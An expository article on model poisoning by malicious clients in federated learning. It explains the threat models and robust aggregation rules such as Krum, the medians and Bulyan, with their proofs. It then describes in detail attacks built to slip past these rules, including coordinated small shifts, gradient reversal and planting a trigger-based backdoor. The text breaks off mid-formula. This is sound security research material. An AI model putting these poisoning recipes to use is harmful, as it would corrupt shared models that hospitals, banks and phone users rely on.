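# Model poisoning by malicious clients in federated learning

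## How federated learning works and where a client can cheat

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or volunteers' computers. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all the clients and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where the useful data include passwords and private messages. Medicine has a similar difficulty, with fewer and larger participants. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large while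 their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

The weak point is the message from client to server. Only the client could have computed the numbers in it, and a dishonest client can send other numbers instead, which researchers call model poisoning.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps. The server selects n clients from those available. The clients download the shared model, also called the global model, which is a list w of d numbers, its parameters. Client i trains on its own data, ends up with slightly different parameters w_i, and sends back the difference Δ_i = w_i − w, its update. The server then aggregates the updates and applies the result:

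w_new = w + (η/n) · (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n)

Here η is the server's step size, which sets how far the global model moves in one round. With η = 1, the new model is the average of the clients' models. For example, if a model has a single parameter, w = 0.50, and four clients send updates of 0.02, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the average update is 0.02 and the next round starts from 0.52. In a real model, the server repeats this arithmetic for each of the d parameters.

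Published versions of the formula differ slightly, which can confuse comparisons. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, weight all clients equally, as above, following other work on poisoning. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, divide by the total number of clients instead of the n in the round, so their η has to be larger for the same effect.

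Two standard algorithms differ in how much work a client does before it sends an update. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client i computes one gradient g_i, the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction. In the notation above, Δ_i = −α·g_i, where α is the client's learning rate. In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes many such steps, each starting where the last one ended, and sends only the total change to the model. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps and sends a single Δ_i. FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which the client takes one step on all its data.

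Clients do the extra local work because bandwidth is limited. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, while extra computation on a charging phone has almost no downside. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronized gradient descent.

Averaging neural networks can produce a bad model if they start from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognizers on separate samples of 600 images. Their average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. In FedAvg, every client begins the round from the same w. The clients' models still drift apart over many local steps because each fits its own small dataset, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note large differences between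 the parameters of individual honest models. A server looking for suspicious updates must therefore distinguish them from honest updates that already differ from one another.

### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, whose clients are phones and other small devices, from cross-silo systems, whose clients are organizations.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
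|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | thousands to billions | 2 to about 100 |
| Clients in one round | a small fraction, typically 50 to 5,000 | usually all |
| Repeat participation | a device probably takes part once at most | the same clients return every round |
| Identity | the server cannot address a particular device | each client has a name or identity |
| Failures | 5 percent or more of the chosen devices may drop out | few |

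The usual cross-device example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, where phones help train the model that predicts the next word. A phone might join a round only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, so that its owner doesn't notice. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) gives a cross-silo example in WeBank, a Chinese online bank that uses federated learning to predict credit risk. Health care is also moving toward federated learning. The Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes a Canadian system, still in development, that would let researchers analyze health data without moving patient information between institutions.

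A dishonest client has very different opportunities in the two settings. If a keyboard app runs on 100 million phones and training takes 5,000 rounds with 1,000 phones in each, there are 5 million places, so a given phone has about a one-in-twenty chance of taking part even once. A malicious hospital in a group of ten contributes a tenth of the average in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, however, that a deployed phone model keeps learning after it has converged, so an attacker who was not selected this month can wait for a later round.

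### What a malicious client controls

The server receives d numbers from a client and cannot independently check how they were produced. To do so, it would have to repeat the training on the client's data, which federated learning is designed to keep with the client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed in 2018 that existing frameworks did not verify the training at all. Some systems also hide individual updates from the server by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

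Privacy also makes it harder to keep a record of each client's past behavior. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server does not need to know where an update came from, and that clients could send updates without identifying information through an anonymity network such as Tor. This protects users, but it also means nobody can tell which phone sent an earlier update. The same paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates but leaves them outside its scope.

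Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who controls one or several clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses the training data on those clients and how they train, including the number of passes, the learning rate and the quantity being minimized. The attacker can also overwrite the result of training before sending it, and can behave differently from round to round. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of Δ_i. If the last client in the four-client example reports −4 instead of 0.03, the average update becomes about −0.99 and w falls from 0.50 to −0.49.

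Some things stay out of reach. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule, which is the formula by which the server turns updates into one change, and cannot interfere with the honest clients' training. In a cross-device system the server also decides at random which clients take part, so the attacker has to wait for a captured phone to come up. (An attacker who has taken over the server itself has no need of malicious clients.)

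A weaker attacker can corrupt only the data. The phone's software runs unmodified, trains on the bad examples and reports the result. This is called data poisoning, and one common method is label flipping. With L classes numbered from 0, the attacker changes label l to L − l − 1, so in digit recognition every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8. Data poisoning is an older problem than model poisoning. In ordinary centralized training, the attacker typically controls a good share of the training data and nothing else, whereas in federated learning the attacker can control the entire training process for a few participants.

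A client that writes its own updates can send any update that poisoned data would produce, so in this sense data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Such a client can also send updates that no data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is 1 when x is the larger number and 0 when it is the smaller. No data will produce a gradient of 50 or −3, but a client that controls its update can send either.

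It is harder to say how much this extra freedom helps an attacker. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but knew of no formal statement of this. The comparison also depends on how many clients each attacker can reach. Feeding bad data to a phone is much easier than breaking into its operating system, so a data poisoner can probably reach more phones. Many attacks combine the two, training on mislabeled examples and then altering the update. These are also model poisoning, since the client tampers with the update itself, though Zhang and colleagues classify them separately as hybrid attacks.

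### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy on all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard it as a serious threat to commercial services, partly because modest damage is hard to notice. A competitor could profit from holding a provider's model to 80 percent accuracy when it would have reached 85. The provider has no unpoisoned model to compare it with and may conclude that 80 percent is the best the task allows.

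A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs, such as ten particular photographs or all images of one class. A backdoor is hidden behavior that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs while it works normally on the rest. Sometimes the attacker has to add a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to the input. In what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something the input already contains. For example, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Their more worrying example is a road-sign model that classifies a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would not have to alter any billboards, and every car running the model would make the mistake.

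Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, while Khan and colleagues treat backdoors as one kind of targeted attack. Khan and colleagues also call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs. That is true by number of inputs, but the stop-sign example suggests that this number can be a poor measure of harm. A successful backdoor would barely change overall accuracy, so researchers score backdoors separately by the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

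The categories also overlap. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a feature that happens to be present in every test example, and so carries out an untargeted attack, perhaps unintentionally.

Attacks differ just as much in the information they need. A client that takes part in a round has the current w, its own data and the update that honest training would produce. That is enough for the crudest methods in Zhang and colleagues' catalog. The client can send d random numbers, or reverse and magnify its honest update, sending −λΔ_i for some positive λ.

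An attacker who controls f of the n clients can estimate what the other n − f are sending by first training its own clients honestly, then computing the average and spread of their updates. The estimate is better when clients hold similar data. Some attacks require the honest clients' actual updates, which the attacker would have to intercept on their way to the server. Zhang and colleagues call such attackers omniscient. Khan and colleagues grant their attacker this knowledge by default but remove it in some experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who focus on deployed systems, let the attacker see only the data on compromised devices and consider access to everyone's data impractical. Both choices are defensible, because a defense that survives an omniscient attacker will also survive a less informed one, but an attack that needs omniscience is weak evidence of danger to a deployed system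 such as a phone keyboard.

Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, as most papers on defenses do. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. An attacker who does not know the rule can guess one and design the attack for it.

Even an attacker's knowledge of w depends on the kind of access they have. Avent and colleagues say that federated learning generally lets the attacker see the parameters, because the server sends them to every selected client. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a data poisoner sees nothing of the model. Both are right, because they describe different attackers. The keyboard makes its suggestions with one model while the phone trains another in the background, so someone who only types on the keyboard learns nothing about the model in training. Only someone who has broken into the phone can read the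 model in training, and if they control just one phone, their copy is soon out of date.

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. The term comes from work at the research institute SRI in 1978 on how many computers a system needs so that a few faulty ones cannot mislead the rest. Leslie Lamport turned the problem into a story about generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them send conflicting messages. The generals were Albanian until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, suggested Byzantine as less likely to offend anyone. "The Byzantine Generals Problem", which Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, shows that if messages carry no signatures, agreement requires more than three times as many generals as traitors.

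Federated learning borrows the traitors from the Byzantine generals problem but little else. A trusted server decides the result, so the clients do not have to agree with one another and the one-third limit on traitors does not carry over. The attackers are f of the n clients, and they can send any updates and choose them together. Avent and colleagues treat Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted poisoning, though a client that can send any update can also use it to plant a backdoor, which is a targeted attack.

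## Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as replacements for averaging

When a server averages updates, a single malicious client can choose the result exactly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. Suppose the server computes

F = λ_1·Δ_1 + λ_2·Δ_2 + … + λ_n·Δ_n

with no weight equal to zero, and client n wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

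Δ_n = (1/λ_n) · (U − λ_1·Δ_1 − … − λ_(n−1)·Δ_(n−1))

The other clients' terms cancel and F = U. In plain averaging every weight is 1/n, so the client sends n·U minus the sum of the other updates. In the earlier four-client example, the three honest updates add up to 0.05, so a client that wants an average of −1 sends −4.05. Unequal weights only change what it has to send. A weight of zero would exclude the client, but the server would first have to know which client is malicious.

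The attacker has to know the other updates to make the average exactly U. If it has to guess their sum, the average misses U by the error of the guess divided by n, which does little to protect the server.

Blanchard and colleagues, in work published at NIPS as *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, considered many computers training one model together, each sending one gradient per round, as in FedSGD. Their proof means the server needs a rule that is not a weighted sum. A robust aggregation rule is meant to give a usable result even when some updates are malicious.

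### Krum

Replacing the average with the update that has the smallest sum of squared distances to the others protects against one attacker but not two. That sum is smallest at the average of all the updates, so one attacker can drag the average far away while an accomplice sends the average itself.

In an example with seven clients and a one-parameter model, the server picks the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. One attacker sends 50 and a second sends 9.18, which is the average of all seven values. The sum of squared distances is about 2,000 for 9.18 and about 2,420 for 1.4, the lowest sum among the honest values, so the server picks 9.18. If the first attacker sends 5,000 instead, the second can get 834 selected.

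The trouble comes from distances to remote updates, and Krum leaves those out. (Krum was a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) The server gives each update i a score,

s(i) = the sum of ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates j nearest to i

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The update with the lowest score wins, and the server applies that one alone.

Now let both attackers send 50. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers three neighbors:

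| Update | Three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 50 (each) | 50, 1.4, 1.1 | about 4,753 |

Krum picks 0.9, while the plain average is about 15.0. The two attackers are at distance zero from each other, but each needs three neighbors, and two of those have to be honest. The server has to set f, the number of attackers it assumes, in advance. If f is too low, a large enough group of attackers can supply all of one another's neighbors.

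Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, and its running time grows as n²·(d + log n). Blanchard and colleagues considered a more direct method that examines every group of n − f updates and keeps the most tightly packed one, but with 100 clients and 20 attackers there are about 5 × 10^20 such groups.

Krum also discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum m times, removing the selected update from the pool each time. Later papers usually compute the scores once and take the m lowest. In the seven-client example with m = 3, Multi-Krum averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.0.

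### Medians and the trimmed mean

Other rules treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues analyzed two of them in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The coordinate-wise median takes, for each of the d parameters, the median of the n numbers the clients sent. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a fraction β of those numbers from each end and averages the rest, with β at least f/n and below one half.

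In the example the median is 1.1. The trimmed mean removes both 50s and the two lowest values, 0.7 and 0.9, leaving 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average about 1.17. Both results are slightly above the honest average because both attackers sent high values. But as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, both results stay within the range of the honest values in every coordinate. The combined update may be one that no client sent, since its first coordinate can come from one client and its second from another.

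The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector. It is the point v that minimizes the sum of the distances ‖v − Δ_i‖. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, so an update pulls it harder the farther away it is. Every update pulls the geometric median equally hard, so an attacker gains little by sending 5,000 instead of 50. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, here 1.1. In higher dimensions it has no closed-form formula, but *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) points to an approximation that takes time nearly proportional to n·d, as averaging does.

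These three rules tolerate attackers as long as they make up fewer than half the clients. In general, no rule can tolerate more, because a malicious half could behave exactly like an honest group with different data, and the server could not tell which half is honest.

Yin and colleagues also asked how much accuracy such protection has to cost. Let each client hold N examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. For strongly convex problems, whose error surface is a single bowl, they proved that no algorithm can have an error below the order of

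(f/n)/√N + 1/√(n·N)

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the attackers, and the second comes from limited data. The trimmed mean achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors if extreme gradient values are rare enough. The median has an extra error of order 1/N, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. This extra error matters little for 100 institutions, 10 of them malicious, with 10,000 examples each. Ignoring constants, the two unavoidable terms are then 0.001 each and the extra one is 0.0001. With 1,000 phones, 10 of them malicious, and 25 examples on each, the unavoidable terms are 0.002 and 0.006 and the extra one is 0.04. The median can therefore be a poor choice when many clients hold very little data.

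These rates leave out the number of parameters, d. Under weaker assumptions about the honest gradients, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the error of both coordinate-wise rules at √d times the best achievable error. If a million coordinates each have a small error of the same size, the overall error vector is a thousand times as long as the error in any one coordinate.

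Xie and colleagues compared several rules on handwritten digits, with 20 clients, six of which sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed. With the geometric median, training went as if there had been no attack. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower, and Krum was one of the two worst robust rules. Krum was also among the slowest when there were no attackers, as expected of a rule that uses only one client's update per round. Random numbers that large are easy to resist, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the rules would perform against attackers who choose their numbers carefully.

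### What Krum's theorem promises

Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for Krum that holds whatever the attackers send, even if they know the rule and every honest gradient. Let g be the true gradient. The theorem assumes that the honest clients' gradients are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, and that their expected squared distance from g is d·σ². So σ is the typical noise in one coordinate, and √d·σ is the typical length of the whole noise vector. There are two further conditions:

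2f + 2 < n  and  C(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖

where

C(n, f)² = 2·( n − f + [f·(n − f − 2) + f²·(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) )

(The paper writes η for C, but here η is the server's step size.) Krum's expected output then lies within C·√d·σ of g. Because that distance is less than the length of g, the expected output points less than 90 degrees away from g. With suitable step sizes and a reasonably well-behaved error surface, training moves toward a region where the gradient is small.

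The proof is hardest when Krum picks a malicious update. That update's score is no higher than any honest update's, so bounding the honest scores is enough. An honest update has n − f − 2 neighbors, which leaves f + 1 other updates outside its neighborhood. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and every neighbor is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest updates therefore bound the honest scores, even when some neighbors are malicious. The selected malicious update also has honest neighbors, at least n − 2f − 2 by the paper's count, and its low score keeps it close to them. The condition 2f + 2 < n makes that count positive.

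The noise condition is very hard to meet. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, C is about 21, so the true gradient has to be 21 times as long as the typical noise in one client's gradient. Clients can reduce the noise by using more examples per gradient, since a batch of b examples divides it by √b. But if the noise and the gradient start out equally long, the batches have to become about 430 times larger. Even the seven-client example fails the condition, since C is about 7.3 and the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and their product of 1.7 is larger than the honest average of 1.02. Krum still gave a sensible answer in that example. The condition is sufficient for good behavior but not necessary, so a model that fails it loses the guarantee but isn't necessarily poisoned.

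In large models the factor √d is the main difficulty. Every additional parameter adds noise, but the true gradient grows only if the loss still changes with that parameter. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, while the noise from sampling examples generally doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues say that once ‖g‖ is below C·√d·σ, Byzantine clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice. The theorem guarantees that training reaches an almost flat part of the error surface, but it gives no protection after that.

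Adding clients does not help either. If attackers remain 10 percent of clients, C rises from about 21 with 100 clients to about 157 with 1,000. In an average of honest updates, by contrast, the noise falls as clients are added.

The medians have noise conditions of the same form. Xie and colleagues proved that √(n − f) can replace C for the coordinate-wise median. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, this factor is about 9.5, while the geometric median's is about 21, similar to Krum's. With 30 attackers, the factors are 8.4 for the coordinate-wise median, 29 for the geometric median and 59 for Krum. All three conditions still include √d and assume that honest clients' data come from one distribution, which is rarely true of phones and hospitals.

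### A change hidden in one coordinate

An attacker can also exploit the factor √d. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that an attacker can make a very large change to a single coordinate of an update and still have Krum select that update.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates have noise of 0.001 in each. An honest update is then about 1 away from the true gradient, because √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1, and two honest updates are about 1.41 apart. The attacker sends its best estimate of the true gradient but shifts one coordinate by 0.9. This update is about √(1 + 0.81), or 1.35, from an honest one. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it, although one parameter is off by 900 times the normal noise. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues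 (2019) compare this to the diagonal of a cube. A cube with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √3 in three dimensions and √d in d dimensions, so points that differ by at most 1 in each coordinate can be far apart when d is large.

An attacker can repeat the shift every round. The error surface of a neural network has many low points, some much worse than others, and a steady push in one coordinate may lead training into one of the worse ones. This is consistent with Krum's theorem, since the model still settles where the gradient is small, but the resulting model may be useless. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that convergence is not enough.

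Their remedy, Bulyan, combines both kinds of rule. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the selected update to a shortlist, until the shortlist holds n − 2f updates. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the values closest to it, leaving out the 2f farthest. Krum removes updates that are far away overall, and the second step removes large changes in single coordinates. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the result is within order 1/√d of some honest update in every coordinate. In the million-parameter example, the most an attacker can shift one coordinate falls from about 1 to about 0.001, up to a constant.

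However, Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 so that enough updates remain for Krum to work on and honest values form the majority of the shortlist. Two attackers require at least 11 clients, which rules it out for the group of seven. Its guarantee also depends on Krum's noise condition, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same constant C for both. So although Bulyan limits what an attacker can hide in one coordinate, its guarantee is no easier to apply to a large model than Krum's.

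| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | Out of 100 clients | Computing cost grows as | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | none | 0 | n·d | 15.0 |
| Krum | f < (n − 2)/2 | 48 | n²·(d + log n) | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | f < (n − 2)/2 | 48 | n²·(d + log n) | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 49 | n·d on average | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 49 | n·d·log n, by sorting | 1.17 |
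| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 49 | nearly n·d, approximately | 1.1 |
| Bulyan | f ≤ (n − 3)/4 | 24 | n²·d | needs 11 clients |

The n² growth in computation for some of these rules was less of a problem in practice than it looks, at least in a computing cluster. Damaskinos and colleagues built Multi-Krum and Bulyan into Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow and measured overheads of 19 percent and 43 percent with no attack under way. The limits on f are a less reliable basis for choosing a rule, since they only show when a guarantee of some kind exists. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) got past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan with small, coordinated changes.

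### Multi-Krum and the robustness coefficient

The guarantees so far are hard to compare because each has its own assumptions about noise. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common scale that needs no assumption about how the updates arise. Take any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ · var(S)

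where var(S) is the average squared distance of the group's members from their mean. The inequality has to hold for every such group because the server does not know which clients are honest. A smaller κ is better. In training with full gradients, the squared length of the gradient that remains after many rounds is at most 4κ times a bound on how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

In the seven-client example, the honest variance is about 0.054. The squared error divided by that variance is 0.12 for the median, 0.27 for Krum, 0.40 for the trimmed mean and about 3,650 for the average. These ratios are for one set of inputs, but κ has to be large enough for the worst set. No finite κ is large enough for averaging, because the attackers can always send a larger number.

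Allouah and colleagues proved that κ can never be below f/(n − 2f). The trimmed mean's κ is close to this bound when there are few attackers, but the values they give for Krum and both medians stay near a constant however small f is. One reason is that these three rules generally don't return the average even when every client is honest.

A rule that is robust for one κ is also robust for every larger κ, so a published value may say more about the proof than about the rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define the optimal robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works:

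κ* = the supremum of ‖F − mean(S)‖² / var(S)

over all possible inputs and all groups S of n − f updates. In February 2026 they proved that κ* is finite for Multi-Krum whenever n > 2f and m is at most n − f. Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum without a guarantee of this kind. The paper calls its result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true of this definition. Damaskinos and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that Multi-Krum has the weaker property in Krum's theorem, for m up to n − f − 2, but they needed identically distributed gradients and a noise condition with √d. The new proof needs neither.

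It rests on an overlap. The n − f updates nearest to any given point must share at least n − 2f members with S, so an update with a low score cannot be far from the mean of S. The lowest scores are low enough for this to be useful, because the m selected updates have an average score of at most twice var(S). At most f of the selected updates can lie outside S, and this limits how far they can move the average. For m = n − f, which gives the best bound, the result is

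4f/(n − 2f) ≤ κ* ≤ ( √(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f) )² / (n − 2f)

with the lower bound proved for n > 3f. The exact value is still unknown. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, κ* is between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, while the floor for any rule is 0.125. The two ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum has the smaller coefficient, though they point that way and agree with experiments. The upper bound also has slack in it. With no attackers and m = n, Multi-Krum is plain averaging and κ* is 0, but the formula gives 1. Bareilles and colleagues leave the coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem.

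The lower bound comes from a simple case. Out of 100 clients, 80 honest ones send 0, 10 honest ones send −1 and 10 malicious ones send 0.99. Multi-Krum with m = 90 drops the 10 honest updates at −1 and keeps the malicious ones, because −1 is slightly farther than 0.99 from the 0 that most clients send. The remaining updates average 0.11, while the honest updates average −0.11.

The number of parameters does not appear in κ*, but it still affects the allowed error through var(S), which adds up the variance of all d coordinates. In the million-parameter example that sum is 1, so a κ* of 0.5 allows an error of about 0.7, and the definition permits all of it to fall on one parameter.

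## Attacks computed to pass the robust rules

A robust rule easily handles a client that sends 50 when the honest clients send about 1. A more careful attacker studies the rule first, then solves an optimization problem to find updates that the rule will accept and that do the most damage to the global model. Honest updates differ because each client trains on different examples, and the attacker keeps the malicious updates within that spread. A wider spread allows more harmful updates to pass.

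### Shifting every coordinate a little

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg spread the damage over all d parameters. The malicious clients first train honestly and pool their results. For each parameter j they compute the average μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of their own values, and then all of them send

μ_j + z·σ_j

with the same z for every parameter. They don't need the honest clients' updates, provided their own data are typical.

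The formula for z is meant to make the malicious value the median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie farther out than theirs. Sorted by size, the values are then 24 honest, 24 malicious and 2 honest. The 25th and 26th are both malicious, so the median is too.

If honest values follow a normal distribution, z should be the point that two honest clients exceed on average. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* calculates the share of clients below that point as (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. But the malicious clients all send the same value, so only the 26 honest ones can land beyond it. The correct share is 24/26, or about 0.92, which gives a z of about 1.43. At 1.75, only one honest client would lie beyond the malicious value on average, and the attackers would control the median in about 28 percent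 of coordinates, compared with about 60 percent at 1.43. Judging by a review, the conference submission apparently counted only honest clients. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) also count only honest clients in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*.

With fewer attackers, z has to be much smaller. If 12 of 51 clients are malicious, 14 honest clients' values must lie beyond theirs, and z falls to 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 and z = 1.5 in their main experiments, with 10 to 12 malicious clients out of 51. Shifts that large usually put the malicious values beyond the median, but they can still do harm because the trimmed mean keeps some of those values and Krum compares only the distances between updates.

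A short calculation explains Krum's weakness. If honest updates have independent noise of σ in each coordinate, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². A malicious update's squared distance is about (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest update and zero from its accomplices. With 5 malicious clients out of 25, Krum scores each update by adding up its 18 smallest squared distances. An honest update scores about 36dσ² and a malicious one about 14(1 + z²)dσ², which is lower as long as z is below about 1.25. When Özfatura and colleagues tested this case with Multi-Krum, every malicious update got through at z = 1 and none did at z = 1.5. The calculation is only rough. For 12 attackers out of 51 it gives a limit of 1.36, but in the original experiments on handwritten digits Krum still selected malicious updates at z = 1.5.

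The best-known result is that 20 percent of corrupt clients cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, by 50 percent. This is a proportion. The unattacked model reached only 59.6 percent, and the reported drop for Krum is 66 percent, which would be impossible in percentage points. The drops at z = 1 translate as follows:

| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
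| Averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Halving the accuracy therefore means losing about 30 points. Another experiment supports this reading. When every client shifted its values by one standard deviation, accuracy was 20.9 percent, close to the figure for Krum. Krum applies a single update, and here it kept choosing a malicious one.

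Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. It is still unsafe, since a single attacker could send a huge update instead. But the result shows that a rule that discards updates can increase an attacker's influence when it discards honest ones. One conference reviewer noted that the paper doesn't say whether the malicious clients in the experiments had seen the honest updates, so the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the attack works without seeing them.

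Attackers can also use the same margin to plant a backdoor. They train a model on images with a bright 5-by-5 square in one corner, labeled as they choose, and penalize parameters that move too far from the honest average. They then force any parameter still outside the permitted range back into it. With z = 0.2 and 12 of 51 clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 95 percent of marked CIFAR-10 images under Krum and 81 percent under the trimmed mean, but only 7 percent under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6 percent to 52.5 percent under Krum and 55.6 percent under the trimmed mean.

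A larger z does more damage per accepted update, but fewer malicious values survive. Özfatura and colleagues measured this trade-off with a deeper network on CIFAR-10, which reached 88.5 percent accuracy without an attack. Five of the 25 clients were malicious:

| z | Accuracy, trimmed mean | Accuracy, Multi-Krum | Accuracy, Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72.7% | 55.8% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
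| 1 | 47.9% | 45.3% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 | 45.1% | 87.4% | 86.5% |

The formula gives z = 0.25 here, which is never the most damaging value in the table. At z = 0.5, the trimmed mean kept 98 percent of the malicious values, and accuracy was half what it was at z = 0.25. An attacker who can adjust z to suit the rule can therefore do considerably more damage.

### Reversing the gradient

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's inner product manipulation (2020) uses the direction in which the model should be moving, which a shift of z standard deviations ignores. Training makes progress only if the server's combined update has a positive inner product with the average honest update, G, meaning that the two point less than 90 degrees apart. Every attacker sends −zG to try to make that inner product negative.

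Under plain averaging the result is

((n − f) − f·z)/n · G

which points backward once z exceeds (n − f)/f. Ten attackers out of 50 need z above 4, while 24 need only about 1.1.

A small z is enough against Krum. The malicious update's squared distance from an honest one is about dσ² + (1 + z)²‖G‖², compared with 2dσ² between two honest updates. The malicious update is closer whenever (1 + z)·‖G‖ is less than √d·σ. If the noise in an honest update has a length of 1 and G has a length of 0.3, the attackers can use any z up to about 2.3. Krum then applies only −zG, which moves the model in a direction that increases the loss. Krum's theorem excludes this case by requiring the gradient to be much longer than the noise, but late in training the gradient is usually shorter than the noise.

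Rules that work coordinate by coordinate are harder to reverse because their output stays within the range of the honest values. The attackers can change the output's sign only where some honest values are positive and others negative. The attack also needs a large share of malicious clients, which Özfatura and colleagues consider a major drawback. Attackers who don't intercept honest updates have to estimate G from their own data.

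### Designing the attack for one rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote out the attacker's optimization problem and solved it approximately for particular rules. Let s_j be +1 if parameter j would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attackers choose their updates to maximize

s · (w_before − w_after)

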